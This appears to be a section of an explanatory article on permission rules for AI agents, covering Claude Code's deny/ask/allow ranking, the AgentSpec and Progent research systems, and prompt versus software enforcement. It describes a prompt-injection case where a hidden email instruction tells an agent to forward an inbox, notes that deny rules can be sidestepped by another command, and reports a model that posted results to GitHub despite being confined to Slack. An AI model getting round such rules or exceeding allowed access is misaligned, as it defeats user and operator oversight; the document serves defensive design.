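| Command the model wants to run | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `aws s3 ls` | Deny `aws *`, allow `aws s3 ls` | Blocked |
| `git push origin main` | Ask `git push *`, allow `git *` | The program asks the user |
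| `git commit` | Allow `git *` | Runs |

The first result may surprise the user, because the command only lists files in Amazon's cloud storage and the user has allowed exactly that command. But a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule, so the user has to replace the broad deny rule with narrower ones. If no rule matches, the result depends on the mode the user has chosen. In manual mode, the program asks before running anything it doesn't recognise as read-only.

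This is a strict ranking, in which one deny rule outweighs any number of allow rules. A deny rule resembles the forbidden actions of the Advice-MDP, and an ask rule resembles the permission requirement in TRAC. The ranking also applies across company, project and user settings, so a denial in any of them overrides permission in the others. Anthropic's documentation lists an exception for machines without company-managed settings or a company account, where an add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

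The same words can rank differently in another program. In the agent software that Docker's *Permissions* documents, the mode the user has chosen overrides an ask rule from the agent's author, but an ask rule that the user sets during a session always applies. The order can even change within Claude Code, which can run commands in a sandbox where the operating system limits the files and network addresses they can reach. According to a University of Vermont guide, permission to read a file overrides a ban on reading it in the sandbox settings, so a user who has learned that "deny wins" would expect the opposite.

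Claude Code compares a deny rule with the text of a command, and a different command can often start the same program. The agent can then get around the rule, just as the robot can reach a place on its map by another move when only one move is banned. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold.

Ask rules take up operator time. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval, and warn that too many questions lead to "prompt fatigue". A user who has approved thirty harmless commands may not read the next one. Claude Code lets the user answer a question with "don't ask again", which for many commands saves a new allow rule for later sessions. Like a label on the map, the saved rule can become outdated.

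### AgentSpec and Progent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for more detailed rules, each made up of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid (the trigger), a rule might test whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet (the check) and stop the robot if it is not (the enforcement). Other possible enforcements are asking the user, having the model reconsider, and carrying out a different action.

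The researchers tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. In the first test, a coding agent received 750 risky requests and wrote programs for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%), or 91% excluding two categories in which no program contained the relevant fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one in six questions to users would have been unnecessary.

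With rules, the household robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without rules. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In tests with a simulated car, the rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios. But the researchers had descriptions of the risks when they wrote the rules, so these results don't show how well the rules would handle unforeseen hazards.

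The checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run. Writing the rules takes more work, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model, o1, write them. These rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports 95.56% both as the share of dangerous cases the rules stopped and as the share of stopped cases that were dangerous (precision). It is unclear which of these two quantities the figure measures.

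The mistakes in the generated rules resemble those that people make with labels. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle filled with wine. For the car, the model wrote a rule to stop suddenly at any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

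*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In one example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email from Alice. The list has instructions to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

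Progent's rules specify which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. Rules that forbid a call take effect before rules that allow one, as in Claude Code. Progent blocks any call that no rule mentions, whereas the robot may enter any cell that nobody has marked on its map. Blocking by default protects the user from hazards nobody foresaw, but someone has to list everything the task requires.

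A language model writes that list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, which doesn't use a language model, then compares the old rules with the new ones. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that they allow nothing the old rules didn't. Any other change needs approval. In the example, the rules change as follows:

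1. At first, the agent may only search for Alice's email.
2. After it reads the list, the model proposes adding tools for reading emails and posting to Slack. This allows new calls, so it needs approval.
3. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
4. If the hidden instruction leads the model to propose sending email, the change needs approval, and the user can refuse.

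Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Only 6% of changes to the rules needed approval.

In these tests, however, the system automatically approved every change that needed approval, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval offers little protection when approval is automatic, so the 1.0% mainly reflects how well the language model wrote the rules. The first set of rules, with no later changes, had already lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and each request for new permissions, no attack succeeded.

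The main tests used an agent running on GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the absolute benefit is smaller for models that already resist attacks better.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve the wrong change, and that Progent doesn't cover attacks that affect only what the agent writes to the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The comparison program can detect that a change allows more than before, but not whether the original rules allowed too much.

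### Telling the model and blocking the call

A prohibition in the prompt can cover cases that nobody listed. If an operator tells an agent to keep customer data inside the company, the model may recognise that this includes a screenshot showing a customer's address. A rule for tool calls covers only what its author could describe in terms of tools and arguments, but software applies it the same way on every call, whatever has happened to the context.

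*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot arm controlled by a coding agent. An operator can tell the agent at the start to keep away from an obstacle. By the time the arm gets near the obstacle, tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) may follow that instruction in the context, and the researchers argue that a more capable model doesn't remove this problem. Their system stores the obstacle's position outside the context and checks the whole route before the arm moves. The Caen robot's map stores its labels in much the same way.

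A rule enforced by software can still be the wrong rule. In the simulated company, a rule that allows each payment of up to $20 would allow three $20 payments, which total $60 and exceed the $40 cap. Enforcing the cap requires a running total, much as the instruction about the hall requires remembering the key. Progent's conditions apply only to the arguments of a single call. AgentSpec's checks can use everything the agent has done so far, so they could add up earlier payments if someone wrote the rule that way. When no one can write the rule in advance, a monitor can check for problems instead. OpenAI added one that reviews a whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect.

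Even a limit that software enforces may fail. A long-running model at OpenAI was told to post its results only to Slack, and a sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model posted them to the public site GitHub.

An operator therefore has good reason to use both methods for an important prohibition, such as the ban on outside email. The software can block the message if the model fails to follow the ban. A model told about the ban can look for a permitted way to do the task from the start, rather than after the software rejects its call. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* also recommends small programs that repeat a rule to the model during a long session, and automatic checks of the finished code.
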